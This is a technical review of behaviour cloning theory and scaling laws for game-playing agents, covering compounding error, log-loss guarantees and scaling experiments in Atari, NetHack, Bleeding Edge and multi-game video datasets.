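In a task with 1,000 states, keeping an imitator's total reward within one step's reward of the expert's takes on the order of 10 million demonstrations if the task lasts 100 steps, and a billion if it lasts 1,000.

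They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even if it can query the expert while it plays, as DAgger does. In a state that never came up during training, the learner has no data on the expert's action or on where its own action will lead, and in the worst case they construct, the resulting losses compound. Knowing exactly how the game responds to each action does help, reducing $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$ for a consistent expert.

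### Counting episodes instead of steps

A neural network transfers what it learns between similar screens. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) therefore replaces the number of states with $\log|\Pi|$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the learner can choose from. A more flexible network has a larger $\log|\Pi|$. The result applies to behaviour cloning with the usual cross-entropy loss, which the paper calls the log loss.

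The older analysis bounds the error rate per step by about $\log|\Pi|/m$, where $m$ is the number of demonstrations. It then multiplies by the episode length $T$ to bound the chance of a mistake somewhere in the episode, and by $T$ again to bound the expected reward lost. Foster and colleagues show that the first multiplication is unnecessary. The log probability of a whole episode is the sum of the log probabilities of its actions, plus a part that depends only on the game. Minimising the log loss therefore finds the policy that maximises the probability of the recorded episodes as whole sequences. Standard statistical theory then bounds the chance that the agent departs from a consistent expert anywhere in an episode by roughly $\log|\Pi|/m$, however long the episode is.

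This also removes the problem of changing situations. The agent and the expert stay together until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whether the agent or the expert is playing. If an episode can earn at most $R_{\max}$ in total, the expected gap is at most about

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{m}$$

Suppose $m$ demonstrations limit the chance of a departure to 10% in episodes of 1,000 steps. The loss is then at most 100 steps' reward, as in the first example. If episodes become twice as long, the chance stays at 10% and the loss is at most 200 steps' reward. The older analysis, with $\epsilon$ still at 0.0001, gives a bound of 400. If the only reward is one point for winning, so that $R_{\max} = 1$, the expected loss is at most 0.1 points at any episode length.

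The result has several conditions:

- The network must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, a condition known as realizability.
- The same network must choose the actions at every step. With a separate rule for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $T$, and the quadratic growth that Rajaraman and colleagues found returns.
- The total reward must be bounded. If every step can earn a point, $R_{\max}$ equals $T$ and the gap still grows in proportion to $T$.
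- The expert must always act the same way in the same situation. Otherwise the gap shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

For an inconsistent expert, the slow term is proportional to the square root of a variance that is at most the variance of the expert's return, so it is small if the expert's random choices hardly affect the outcome. In the worst case, with a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed again grows as $T^2$.

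Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the length of episodes from 50 to 500 steps. On a simulated walking robot, the gap to the expert hardly changed with length. On the Atari game *BeamRider* it shrank slightly, possibly because longer episodes contain more examples. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, it grew, since longer sequences required a more complex expert. The experts were trained networks, which always took their preferred action in the walking and Atari tasks, and each imitator had the same design as its expert. The experiments were therefore designed to meet the conditions, and show little about human demonstrators.

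The analysis also weakens the case for DAgger. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method that queries the expert can beat cloning by more than a constant factor. They still expect queries to help on particular problems, and they construct an example. The expert's first move follows a complicated pattern, but a simple second move makes up for any first move. A cloned policy needs many recordings to learn the pattern, while DAgger needs only a few episodes to learn the second move. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) studies learners that model how much reward the expert would earn after each action. It proves that, with recordings alone, these learners can need data in proportion to the number of states, even when episodes last two steps and there are only two candidate reward models.

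### Where the guarantee fails

Work since 2024 has mostly examined what happens when one of these conditions does not hold. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study networks that cannot represent the expert, either because they are too small or because they lack information the expert had, such as memory of earlier events. Even if some network in the class could imitate whole episodes almost perfectly, training with the log loss can select a different one whose error grows in proportion to $T$. They prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step has this problem. Another method avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical.

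More demonstrations cannot reduce approximation error, and in a long game the number of steps can multiply it. This is another reason large networks benefit more from large datasets.

Continuous actions cause a different failure. A network can press the same key as the expert, but it cannot reproduce a robot arm's motion exactly, so it departs slightly from the expert at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the resulting error can grow exponentially with $T$, even when the expert is smooth and consistent and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart using the recordings. The expert's corrections in one would destabilise the other, so a learner that copies what it saw makes one of the two unstable.

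The result covers every method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth policy with at most simple added noise. Simchowitz and colleagues find two ways around it. The first is to use demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), training on the expert's data guarantees agreement only near the expert's trajectories. The second is to use a more complex policy, such as one that commits to several motions at a time (action chunking).

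In two simulated robot tasks, Park and Levine found that policies that chose one motion at a time failed almost completely, even with an unlimited stream of new demonstrations. Policies that committed to 25 motions at a time, a method called chunking, worked. Compounding error may not fully explain the difference. Park and Levine cite a policy that also chooses a motion at every step, but from a delayed observation, and matches chunking on human data.

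In the same study, robot policies kept improving, or at least did not get worse, long after their held-out loss began to rise. One explanation Park and Levine consider is that an overfitted policy closely follows the nearest recorded demonstration, which may keep it from drifting into unfamiliar positions. By contrast, in the walking task of Foster and colleagues, held-out log loss tracked reward closely. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) extends the theory for the log loss to continuous actions by dividing them into intervals and limiting the rounding error.

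The theory also changes if the aim is to play better than the recordings. Foster and colleagues measure the agent against the demonstrator as recorded, slips included. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suppose instead that a good expert makes an unintended move with probability $\eta$ at each step, and ask how many recordings a learner needs to match the expert without the slips. In the worst case the number is multiplied by about

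$$(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$$

With one slip per 100 steps, the factor is about 2.8 for episodes of 100 steps and about 24,000 for episodes of 1,000 steps. Only a fraction $(1-\eta)^T$ of the recordings contain no slips, and after a slip a recording may pass through positions that the error-free expert would never reach.

Querying the expert in the learner's own situations makes the growth polynomial instead of exponential, and under some conditions removes the dependence on length. Sriraman and colleagues saw this difference in a small task where a network added 31 numbers step by step. With 20% noise, cloning learned nothing from more than a million interactions with the expert, while their querying method reached perfect accuracy. But their model of mistakes is idealised, and most of their theorems assume that the learner is given the error rate and the kind of errors.

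### From one expert to many players

All the guarantees for a consistent expert require the demonstrations to come from one policy, as they do in Tuyls and colleagues' experiments. Recordings pooled from several players do not meet this condition, even if each player is consistent.

Foster and colleagues' result for inconsistent experts can still apply to a crowd if we treat the crowd as a single demonstrator who draws a player at random before each game and plays in that player's style. Even if the network sees enough of the game's history to tell the players apart, the theorem guarantees only the crowd's average return. The gap to that average may also close slowly, because the variance in returns can be very large, as in the human NetHack recordings, where a few games score far above the rest.

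A network that sees only the current situation can do worse than every player it learned from. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) considers experts with different goals, such as a driver who values speed and one who values safety. It proves that cloning their pooled data can produce a policy that is worse than some other policy on every goal, even with infinite data, because the learner drives fast in some places and cautiously in others.

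The method pools only the states in which the experts' recorded actions don't conflict, and trains a separate policy for each expert on that pool plus the expert's own data. If there are 10,000 states and the experts differ in 200, the combined dataset has to grow with the 10,000, but each expert's own share only with the 200. The method needs to know who made each recording, and the theory assumes that every expert plays as well as possible for some balance of the goals, which beginners do not.

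DAgger can still work when the first recordings come from many people, as long as one expert labels the situations the agent reaches. If several people label them, their labels may conflict in the same way as their recordings.

The coverage argument also applies to demonstrations from many players of different skill, and their variety can even strengthen it. Suppose a dangerous position comes up in one expert game in 10,000 and in one beginner's game in 50. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 expert games don't include it, but 1,000 beginners' games almost certainly do. Simchowitz and colleagues found this kind of wider spread useful, although their theorem is about a single smooth expert. Sriraman and colleagues mention DART, a method that creates such variety by disturbing an expert's actions during recording, so that the data include the expert's recoveries. In a beginner's game the hero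 may die instead, and a network trained on that recording learns the beginner's response.

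## Tests with one expert: Atari and NetHack

Learning from one expert that follows the same rules in every game avoids the problems of a mix of players. Tuyls and colleagues tested in eight Atari games and in NetHack whether a network with enough parameters and enough recordings would play as well as the expert it copied. Their agents matched the expert in seven of the Atari games but earned less than half of the expert's score in NetHack.

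### The experts and their imitators

Four of the Atari games (*Battle Zone*, *Q\*bert*, *Name This Game* and *Phoenix*) come from a set of five that other researchers chose to represent the whole Atari collection. Tuyls and colleagues dropped the fifth, *Double Dunk*, because they had trouble training a good expert for it. They picked *Space Invaders*, *Bank Heist*, *Boxing* and *Breakout* at random from the other games, excluding *Montezuma's Revenge* because its rewards are extremely rare. They trained each expert for 50 million steps, then recorded about a billion samples of its play. The imitators were convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, with between 1,000 and 5 million parameters.

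The NetHack expert was AutoAscend, the strongest NetHack program at the time, though it played poorly compared with human experts. Its recordings contained about 55 billion samples.

The NetHack imitators were transformers with between 200,000 and 200 million parameters. One part of each network processed the screen, with separate components for the dungeon map, the message line, the hero's statistics, the inventory and a close-up of the nine-by-nine block of squares around the hero. A second part combined all this with the previous action and the history of the game, and picked the next key to press. Only the second part varied in size between networks.

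### Dividing the computation

The table shows the NetHack exponents from the equal-compute method and from a fitted formula, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Aim | Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for samples seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | Equal compute | 0.61 (0.52–0.71) | 0.39 (0.29–0.48) |
| Lowest loss | Fitted formula | 0.590 (0.587–0.593) | 0.410 (0.407–0.413) |
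| Highest return | Equal compute | 0.51 (0.43–0.59) | 0.49 (0.41–0.57) |
| Highest return | Fitted formula | 0.605 (0.601–0.610) | 0.395 (0.390–0.399) |

With ten times the computation, the lowest loss comes from using $10^{0.61} \approx 4.1$ times the parameters and $10^{0.39} \approx 2.5$ times the samples. The highest return comes from 3.2 times the parameters and 3.1 times the samples, close to the equal growth in both that Hoffmann and colleagues found was best for text.

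The fitted formula in the table differs from the one Hoffmann and colleagues used. It treats the logarithm of the loss as a quadratic function of the logarithms of $N$ and $D$:

$$\log L = \beta_0 + \beta_N \log N + \beta_D \log D + \beta_{NN} (\log N)^2 + \beta_{ND} \log N \log D + \beta_{DD} (\log D)^2$$

The squared terms let the surface have a minimum. Tuyls and colleagues fitted the six constants to all their runs at once, then found where the loss is lowest for each budget $C = 6ND$. For return, they used the average score instead of the loss and found its maximum.

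The two methods agree for loss but not for return, where their confidence intervals for model size do not overlap. The very narrow intervals on the fitted formula therefore understate how uncertain the exponents are. Tuyls and colleagues recommend testing both methods on budgets left out of the fit and keeping whichever predicts better.

The training schedule also adds some uncertainty. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend a separate run for each compute budget, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that falls gradually over the length of the run. To save compute, Tuyls and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and used snapshots from one long run as the results for several budgets. They expect the trends to hold under a better schedule, but not the exact exponents.

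### From loss to return

Every network then played the game itself, for 100 episodes in Atari and at least 500 in NetHack. Plotted against network size, the average return at each budget forms a hill where the loss formed a valley. Return also rises smoothly as loss falls. For the network with the lowest loss at each budget, the relationship is approximately

$$R = \frac{1}{a L^{k} + b}$$

where $R$ is the average return, $L$ is the loss, and $a$, $b$ and $k$ are constants fitted separately for each game. Suppose, with invented constants, that $a = 0.001$, $b = 0.0001$ and $k = 2$. A loss of 0.6 then gives a return of about 2,200, a loss of 0.3 gives about 5,300, and a loss of 0.15 gives about 8,200. Each halving of the loss helps, but the return can never exceed $1/b$, which is 10,000 here. A formula of the same shape, with computation in place of loss, describes how the best return at each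 budget grows.

Researchers can therefore estimate the return from the loss, but the fit covers only the best network at each budget. It provides little evidence about two networks of different design or a network far too large or too small for its data.

The smoothness may also depend on how the games award points. NetHack and these Atari games award them often, so a slightly better player scores slightly higher. If a game gave a point only for winning, an imitator could improve for a long time before its score rose. Tuyls and colleagues chose games with frequent rewards for this reason, but they warn that frequent rewards do not guarantee a scaling law.

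### Forecasting an agent before training it

If the fitted lines are right, they should predict the result of a larger run. Tuyls and colleagues checked this in NetHack, since most of their Atari agents had already caught up with the expert and had no room to improve. The forecast from the equal-compute fits went as follows:

1. Choose the number of samples, here 40 billion.
2. Take the line that gives the best number of samples for each budget, and read it backwards to find the budget for which 40 billion is best.
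3. Put that budget into the line for model size. The answer is 138 million parameters for the lowest loss, or 32 million for the highest return.
4. Put the same budget into the line for loss, or for return, to get the predicted result.
5. Train the network and compare.

Their third forecast, for return with 55 billion samples, gave 45 million parameters. A hand calculation from the exponents gives nearly the same number. Going from 40 to 55 billion samples multiplies the data by 1.375, which requires $1.375^{1/0.49} \approx 1.9$ times the computation and therefore $1.9^{0.51} \approx 1.4$ times the parameters.

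The loss almost exactly matched the prediction. Both return agents scored somewhat better than predicted, possibly because the forecast runs used a falling learning rate, which had worked better in preliminary tests. That change should also have lowered the loss, so its near-perfect match may be partly luck.

These are fairly short extrapolations. By the rule $C = 6ND$, the loss forecast required about $3.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, 6.6 times the largest training budget in the fit, and the two return forecasts required 1.5 and 3 times that budget. Predicting the outcome beforehand is still useful, because training took 5 to 6.5 days per network.

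Of the two networks trained on 40 billion samples, the loss-optimal one had about 290 samples per parameter and the return-optimal one 1,250. At the smaller of their two compute budgets, the exponents suggest a network of roughly 57 million parameters for loss and 32 million for return. So an agent built to score well might need more games and fewer parameters than one built to predict well. This may be because the rare moments that decide a game have little weight in the average loss, and more games would contain more of them. That explanation is a guess, and the confidence intervals are also consistent with no difference.

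The fits usually implied that Atari games would need far less data, under a billion samples. For NetHack, even the human recordings would not be enough, since they contain less than a fifth as many samples as Tuyls and colleagues collected from AutoAscend.

### The scores

All the scores in the next table are for the human monk, one of the characters a NetHack player can choose. All the agents except those in the last two rows learned only from recordings.

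| Agent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Best of three offline reinforcement learning methods | 201 |
| Earlier behaviour cloning with a transformer | 1,974 |
| Previous best from recordings alone | 4,504 |
| Scaled behaviour cloning (Tuyls and colleagues) | 7,784 |
| Behaviour cloning, then reinforcement learning in the game | 10,588 |
| AutoAscend | 17,274 |

The scaled agent scores 1.7 times as high as the previous best agent trained on recordings, which had also started from a pretrained network. It reaches 45% of AutoAscend's score.

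It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from scale alone, because earlier cloned agents had less data and smaller networks but also typically saw shorter histories and no inventory. The score of 7,784 and the two scores above it in the table each come from one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### Why Atari agents catch up and NetHack agents stall

A cloned agent can be expected to earn at most the expert's average return, and in Atari the curves rise to that level and then flatten. Tuyls and colleagues found power laws both in *Breakout*, where the expert plays better than any human, and in NetHack, where the expert, AutoAscend, plays much worse than a good human. They conclude that the expert's quality limits how high returns can go but doesn't affect whether a scaling law exists. AutoAscend's average score is 17,274, so an agent cloned from it can't be expected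 to score higher than that, even with a hundred times as many games.

According to the fitted curve, the NetHack agents' return levels off well below that of the expert, AutoAscend, however much computation goes into training. Tuyls and colleagues suspect this is because the imitator lacks information that the expert has. In the Atari games, the imitator sees the same pixels as the expert, and a few recent frames contain nearly all the relevant information. In NetHack, AutoAscend keeps extensive notes on past events and reads details through the game's interface that the original recordings leave out.

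Suppose AutoAscend notes at step 2,000 that it has left a good weapon on the third level, and goes back for it at step 9,000. Its choice is perfectly predictable from its notes, but a network that receives only the last 1,000 steps can't fully predict it, which raises the irreducible loss.

Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, Tuyls and colleagues varied how many past steps the network received as input. The loss fell considerably up to 4,096 steps and only marginally after that. In the second, removing the inventory from the input raised the loss. Both experiments measured loss, though, and neither tested whether the return would have levelled off later.

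The networks behind the scaling laws, however, already had the inventory and trained on stretches of 8,192 steps, so the two gaps explain the poor results of earlier imitators better than they explain the remaining plateau. AutoAscend's games typically run much longer than 8,192 steps, so these networks would still lack some of what the program remembers, and the program may also use other information that they never received. Rohatgi and colleagues' result about networks that lack the expert's information is relevant because the resulting error can grow with the length of the game.

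Other causes of the plateau are possible but untested. The part of the network that reads the screen stayed the same size throughout, so larger transformers may have been working from the same imperfect summary of the map. Compounding error would also lower the return without raising the held-out loss. Tuyls and colleagues say there could be various reasons for the plateau, and they did not measure how the exponents change with the length of the history.

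### A small test with reinforcement learning

In the same paper, Tuyls and colleagues briefly looked for scaling laws in agents that learn NetHack from scratch by reinforcement learning. They trained networks of nine sizes, from 100,000 to 50 million parameters, with budgets between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations, and had each trained network play 1,000 games. They used an easier version of NetHack, with fewer actions and always the same character, because results in the full version were too noisy at these budgets.

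The best agents again needed both more parameters and more interaction as the budget grew. The equal-compute method gave exponents of 0.43 for model size and 0.56 for interaction. The fitted formula gave 0.6 for model size and 0.4 for interaction, after the researchers left out the smallest budgets to improve the fit. Each point comes from a single run, and reinforcement learning runs vary a lot.

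Tuyls and colleagues then asked what it would take to reach 127,000 points, the human average. The first method gave 4.4 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion steps of play, and the second gave 67 billion parameters and 0.93 trillion steps. The answers differ about fifteenfold on each quantity but imply nearly the same total computation, about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which is about five million times the largest budget in the experiment. The forecast is better read as an illustration of the method than as an estimate, and they did not test it.

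### NetHack by late 2026

Reinforcement learning agents have since trained on as much data as the largest imitators. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on 30 billion frames of NetHack. These agents used a controller to choose among several simpler behaviours, and they clearly outperformed agents without that structure. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 40 billion steps.

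Matthews and colleagues rewarded their agents for revealing new parts of the map instead of for score, because an agent can keep raising its score by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters. Their best agent regularly reached both the Gnomish Mines, a side branch that starts on levels 2 to 4, and the Oracle, who appears on levels 5 to 9. Both are early in a dungeon of more than 50 levels. For a similar reason, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* reports a progress measure alongside the score. It is based on the depth and experience level the hero reaches, and its scale comes from human games.

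Language models have gone much further, at least once. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 turns, on its third attempt. The model wrote its own software to read the screen, automate tedious actions and keep notes in files, and it could consult the game's source code. Kenny believes this was the first win by a language model.

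A single win is weak evidence of average play, which *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) measured for six models. With its weights frozen, each model played 40 rounds of ten games, revising its notes and tools between rounds. The mean score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000, while the other five stayed below 2,000. Opus 5.5 started close to the score of the earlier transformer clone and finished below that of the scaled one, though differences in set-up make the comparison rough. It reached its final score after a few hundred games, whereas the clones trained on billions of recorded keypresses, but it had already learned a great deal from text.

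The most reliable winner at NetHack is a search program. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) describe this system, from their software-testing company Antithesis, in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*. It finds a winning sequence of moves within five minutes for nearly 80% of seeds, the numbers that determine the game's random events.

Copying winning games like these may not raise the ceiling, even though they look like better demonstrations than AutoAscend's. A search can try many continuations and keep one in which a reckless move happened to work. A network that copied the recording would learn to make the reckless move without being able to predict whether it would work. Giving the network a longer history would not help, because the missing information is about the future.

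## Tests with many human players

Tuyls and colleagues trained agents to imitate one expert at a time. They left open whether the scaling trend would hold for data from many human players, and suggested testing this on the human NetHack recordings. Researchers could use those recordings to study how dataset size affects learning when some demonstrations are poor. The recordings also include winning games, which AutoAscend's do not.

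Nobody appears to have published that test as of late 2026. The evidence about human players comes from other games, where researchers could record controller or keyboard inputs, and most of it concerns loss.

### Why the human NetHack recordings are hard to use

AutoAscend plays better than most of the people in the NetHack collection but far worse than the best. Hambro and colleagues found that its mean score would put it just inside the top 15% of the 48,454 players. Among players who had ever passed the beginner stage, which ends at a score of 2,000, it ranks only in the top third. The collection includes about 22,000 wins, roughly 1.5% of its games. Because good games last longer, most of the recorded steps come from medium- and high-scoring games, so a network trained on every step would learn from better play than the median score of 836 suggests.

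To supply the missing keypresses, Hambro and colleagues tried a method called behavioural cloning from observations:

1. Let a program press random keys, and save the screens together with the keys.
2. Train a network to guess, from two consecutive screens, which key came between them. Such a network is called an inverse dynamics model.
3. Use it to guess the missing keys in the human recordings.
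4. Clone the human players from the screens and the guessed keys.

The resulting agents scored 5.4 points on average. Agents with the same design scored 554 when cloned from AutoAscend's recordings with the true keypresses. Pressing random keys scored 0.

The gap between 5.4 and 554 is weak evidence against human demonstrators, because the labels were so poor. The inverse dynamics model trained on random play, which reaches a tiny fraction of the game's situations, so it had to predict keypresses in positions unlike any in its training data. Each agent also trained on 1.5 billion frames, less than a sixth of the human collection, and the network size was fixed. Some recordings contain odd symbols or cropped maps, because people played in terminal windows of different sizes and settings.

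### Half a million recordings of one multiplayer game

Pearce and colleagues did not have to label players' actions, because Ninja Theory, the developer of *Bleeding Edge*, recorded their controller inputs. Two teams of four fight over parts of a map, and players have to choose where to go as well as react quickly in combat. The recordings date from September 2020 to October 2022, and each covers one player for about nine minutes. The researchers treated each button as on or off and divided each joystick axis into eleven positions. They removed errors and data from what they call bad actors, but they do not describe filtering by skill.

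They chose human play partly for its variety. In their view, a dataset for this kind of study must be rich enough that larger networks keep improving, and many standard datasets fail because a single fixed policy produced them. Tuyls and colleagues' smooth curves suggest that data from one consistent expert can be enough, at least in NetHack, but data from many players should give a large network more to learn.

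Pearce and colleagues trained their two designs on the same seven-map dataset. The tokenised design reads all 540 tokens of a frame before it predicts the 16 tokens of the action. The other design uses a small convolutional network to compress the frame into a single vector, called an embedding, and the transformer predicts all parts of the action at once. The table gives the exponents for the lowest loss and what they imply for a tenfold increase in computation.

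| How the network reads a frame | Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for samples seen | With 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 tokens | Fitted formula | 0.32 | 0.68 | 2.1 times the parameters, 4.8 times the samples |
| One embedding | Best network at each budget | 0.66 | 0.34 | 4.6 times the parameters, 2.2 times the samples |
| One embedding | Fitted formula | 0.47 | 0.53 | 3.0 times the parameters, 3.4 times the samples |

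Pearce and colleagues prefer the best-network method when training runs are long enough to use it, because the formula makes strong assumptions about the shape of the training curves.

They attribute the difference between the designs to the amount of computation behind each action. A transformer with a million parameters uses about a billion operations per action if it reads 556 tokens per frame, and about 2 million if it reads one embedding. The extra computation lets the same number of parameters represent a more complicated function. A small tokenised network therefore keeps improving for much longer before it reaches its limit, so extra computing budget is better used on more samples than on a larger network.

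The tokenised policy also gets little training signal per token, because only the 16 action tokens out of 556, about 3%, have a target to predict. These targets are ambiguous, since a player who pushes the stick forward may be fleeing an enemy, chasing one or walking to a checkpoint.

Pearce and colleagues simulated both effects in a small experiment on Shakespeare's text. Networks of 4,000 to 17 million parameters learned to predict the next character from the previous 16. When the researchers scored a prediction at every character, the exponent for model size was 0.63. It fell to 0.15 when they scored only the last character and randomly split the possible characters into two groups, so that the network had to predict only the group. In *Bleeding Edge*, the comparable drop is from 0.78 for a tokenised network of the same design that predicts the next image to 0.32 for the policy, both by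 the fitted formula. The two drops are about the same size, which supports the explanation.

The exponent of 0.32 is unreliable. Tokenised policies above 2 million parameters had not levelled off within the budget, so the researchers relied on the formula alone. In the runs, the best size was 2 million parameters at $10^{18}$ operations and 11 million at $10^{19}$. That is a 5.5-fold increase, while an exponent of 0.32 implies about 2.1-fold. They tried only four sizes, so the best size is uncertain, but the mismatch is large.

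These exponents can't show whether learning from many players scales differently from learning from one expert. Tuyls and colleagues' exponent for the lowest loss in NetHack, 0.61, lies between the two exponents for the single embedding. But changing how a network reads the same recordings shifts the exponent by 0.15 or more, which could easily hide any effect of having many players.

The networks also had little information for distinguishing between players. Each received only the last ten frames, or one second of play. That is enough to show a fight in progress but hardly enough to show whether the player is a beginner, so much of the variation between players probably ends up in the irreducible loss. A longer history might lower that loss and let large networks gain more from the data, but Pearce and colleagues did not vary the history length.

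### Linking the loss to the score

Pearce and colleagues did not report how their policies scored when playing *Bleeding Edge*. They argue that the loss is a good substitute for the score as long as the network doesn't train on the same examples many times. To support this, they took pairs of loss and return from the graphs published by Tuyls and colleagues and found a correlation stronger than −0.94 in every game. A lower loss almost always went with a higher return.

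Other researchers had reported only a weak link between held-out loss and performance. Pearce and colleagues attribute this to the use of small, fixed datasets, on which a little overfitting can slightly improve the agent's performance while raising the held-out loss.

The correlation between loss and score comes entirely from agents that copied one skilled demonstrator. For these agents, copying more accurately means playing better. When the data comes from many players, a lower loss means better prediction of all of them, including the unskilled ones, and the reanalysis does not show that the score also improves. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their experts were so skilled that the agents needed no further training before they played, and they leave the question of how scaling depends on dataset quality for later work.

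### Seven thousand hours across forty games

Yue and colleagues address the question more directly, because they varied the amount of unique human play and also let their agents play. They collected over 8,300 hours of play from experienced players in more than 40 games, including *DOOM*, *Quake*, *Fortnite*, *Euro Truck Simulator 2* and a dozen Roblox games. The players differed in hardware, screen size, mouse sensitivity and playing style.

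Their skill probably varied much less than that of the players in the NetHack recordings. The researchers instructed players to record only active play. They flagged videos with too little input, with a key held down for more than 60% of the frames, or with actions to which a small policy network assigned low probability. People then inspected the flagged videos and a random sample of the others to ensure that the collection contained what the researchers call expert gameplay. The check for improbable actions could also have made the data more uniform, since it might flag unusual but good play, although a person made the final decision.

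Less than 1% of the data came from human corrections, a method similar to DAgger. A person watched a trained agent play and took over when it got stuck. The researchers then trained only on the person's actions.

For the scaling test they trained networks of 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on each of the five shares, from 6% to 100%, of a subset of about 7,000 hours. They kept the lowest loss each network reached on test recordings. For the largest network the fit is

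$$L(D) = 1.111 + \left(\frac{17}{D}\right)^{0.2336}$$

where $D$ is the number of training frames. The loss here is the perplexity of the keyboard predictions, which is $e$ raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the network always gave the player's actual keys a probability of 100%.

With an exponent of 0.2336, doubling the data removes about 15% of the reducible loss ($1 - 2^{-0.2336}$). Halving that loss takes about 19 times the data ($2^{1/0.2336}$). Starting from 7,000 hours, that would be about 136,000 hours, or more than 15 years of continuous play. The exponent for recorded play lies within the range of 0.07 to 0.35 that Hestness and colleagues found for text, images and speech.

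According to the formula, using all of the data instead of 6% lowers the perplexity only slightly, from 1.146 to 1.129. The (geometric) average probability that the network gives to the player's keys therefore rises from about 87% to 89%, with a ceiling of 90%. These probabilities are high partly because a player's keys usually stay the same from one twentieth of a second to the next. The remaining gain is probably in the frames where the player changes what they are doing, which matter most for play.

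The fit has three free constants and only five data points. Across the experiment's 17-fold range of data, the reducible loss falls by a little less than half, so even a single halving lies just beyond the tested range. If the true floor were lower than 1.111, the same points would give a smaller exponent, and the loss would fall more slowly but for longer. Videau and colleagues showed, using language models, how poorly such fits estimate the floor.

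The curves for the other three sizes follow power laws too. With half or all of the data, larger networks reached a lower loss and gained more from additional recordings. With very little data, larger networks were not consistently better. So larger networks gain more from larger datasets even when the recordings come from many people, at least for loss and for players who passed a quality check. Larger networks trained on more data also tended to rely more on the picture than on the player's previous keys.

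### How the agents played

Yue and colleagues tested networks in two simple games they had built and in several commercial games. In *Hovercraft* the agent drives around a track, and in *Simple-FPS* its score is the number of hits it lands minus the number it takes. Each network played each of these two games 16 times. For *DOOM* and *Quake*, people who did not know which network was playing watched short videos and counted faults, such as walking into walls, shooting into the air, missing targets or standing idle. The last column below averages the published fault scores over 18 runs. The ± values are standard deviations.

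| Parameters | *Hovercraft*, seconds per lap | *Simple-FPS* score | Faults per 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 41.1 ± 8.8 | 25.3 ± 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 300 million | 41.7 ± 8.2 | 25.1 ± 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 600 million | 38.1 ± 4.2 | 26.5 ± 10.4 | 4.8 |
| 1.2 billion | 36.8 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 3.7 | 4.2 |

The largest network drove fastest, varied least between runs and made the fewest faults. Viewers tended to prefer the videos of larger networks. In *Simple-FPS*, the differences between networks were much smaller than the spread between runs. The fault counts come from clips that often lasted a minute or less, and these counts measure tidy play more than winning.

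Larger networks in this table played somewhat better, but every network trained on the full labelled dataset, so the tests do not show how play improves with more recordings.

Early versions of these agents had good training metrics but played badly because the images they received during play differed from those in training. The recorded videos were compressed, while the live game was not. The training and playing code also shrank images with different functions, whose outputs looked identical to a person but differed enough to affect the network. The researchers narrowed the gap by matching the two functions and adding random distortions during training. A test set made from the same compressed recordings would not have revealed the problem, so an agent can have a low held-out loss and still play badly.

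### Turning video into demonstrations

Seven thousand hours of human play is a lot to record, but people have already posted far more online. OpenAI notes that the obstacle to using these videos is that they show what happened but not the key presses and mouse movements that caused it.

For the 2022 paper *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, OpenAI paid contractors to play *Minecraft* and recorded about 2,000 hours of their play, including their key presses and mouse movements. It used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with the players' actions. OpenAI then trained a model to imitate the players in those videos.

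The method works because labelling a video with the player's actions is easier than playing the game. The inverse dynamics model can use later frames as well as earlier ones. If a door is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player must have pressed the key that opens it. A policy has to choose whether to open the door without the later frame, and that choice depends on what the player wants.

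*NitroGen* uses videos in which players show a picture of their controller on screen, with the buttons lighting up as they press them. A program reads the inputs from the video. This is how the dataset reached 1,000 games, though the coverage is uneven, with more than an hour of video for 846 games and more than 100 hours for only 91. Action role-playing games supply 34.9% of the total. People who display their controller are probably keener than the average player, so the dataset may lean towards skilled play even without filtering.

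The 2022 inverse dynamics model worked only for *Minecraft*. *D2E* (2025) describes one trained on more than 2,600 hours of recordings from many games, which can infer actions in games it never trained on. The newer model is meant to label online video from any game.

The labels contain mistakes, and overall accuracy can hide the important ones, as *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose a NetHack player prays once in 10,000 keypresses. A labelling network that never guesses "pray" could still be right 99.99% of the time, but a policy cloned from its labels would never learn to pray. *Pixels to Keys*, which studies the racing game *Trackmania*, recommends scoring each key separately. This matters a lot for a scaling study because rare actions are exactly what more data should help with.

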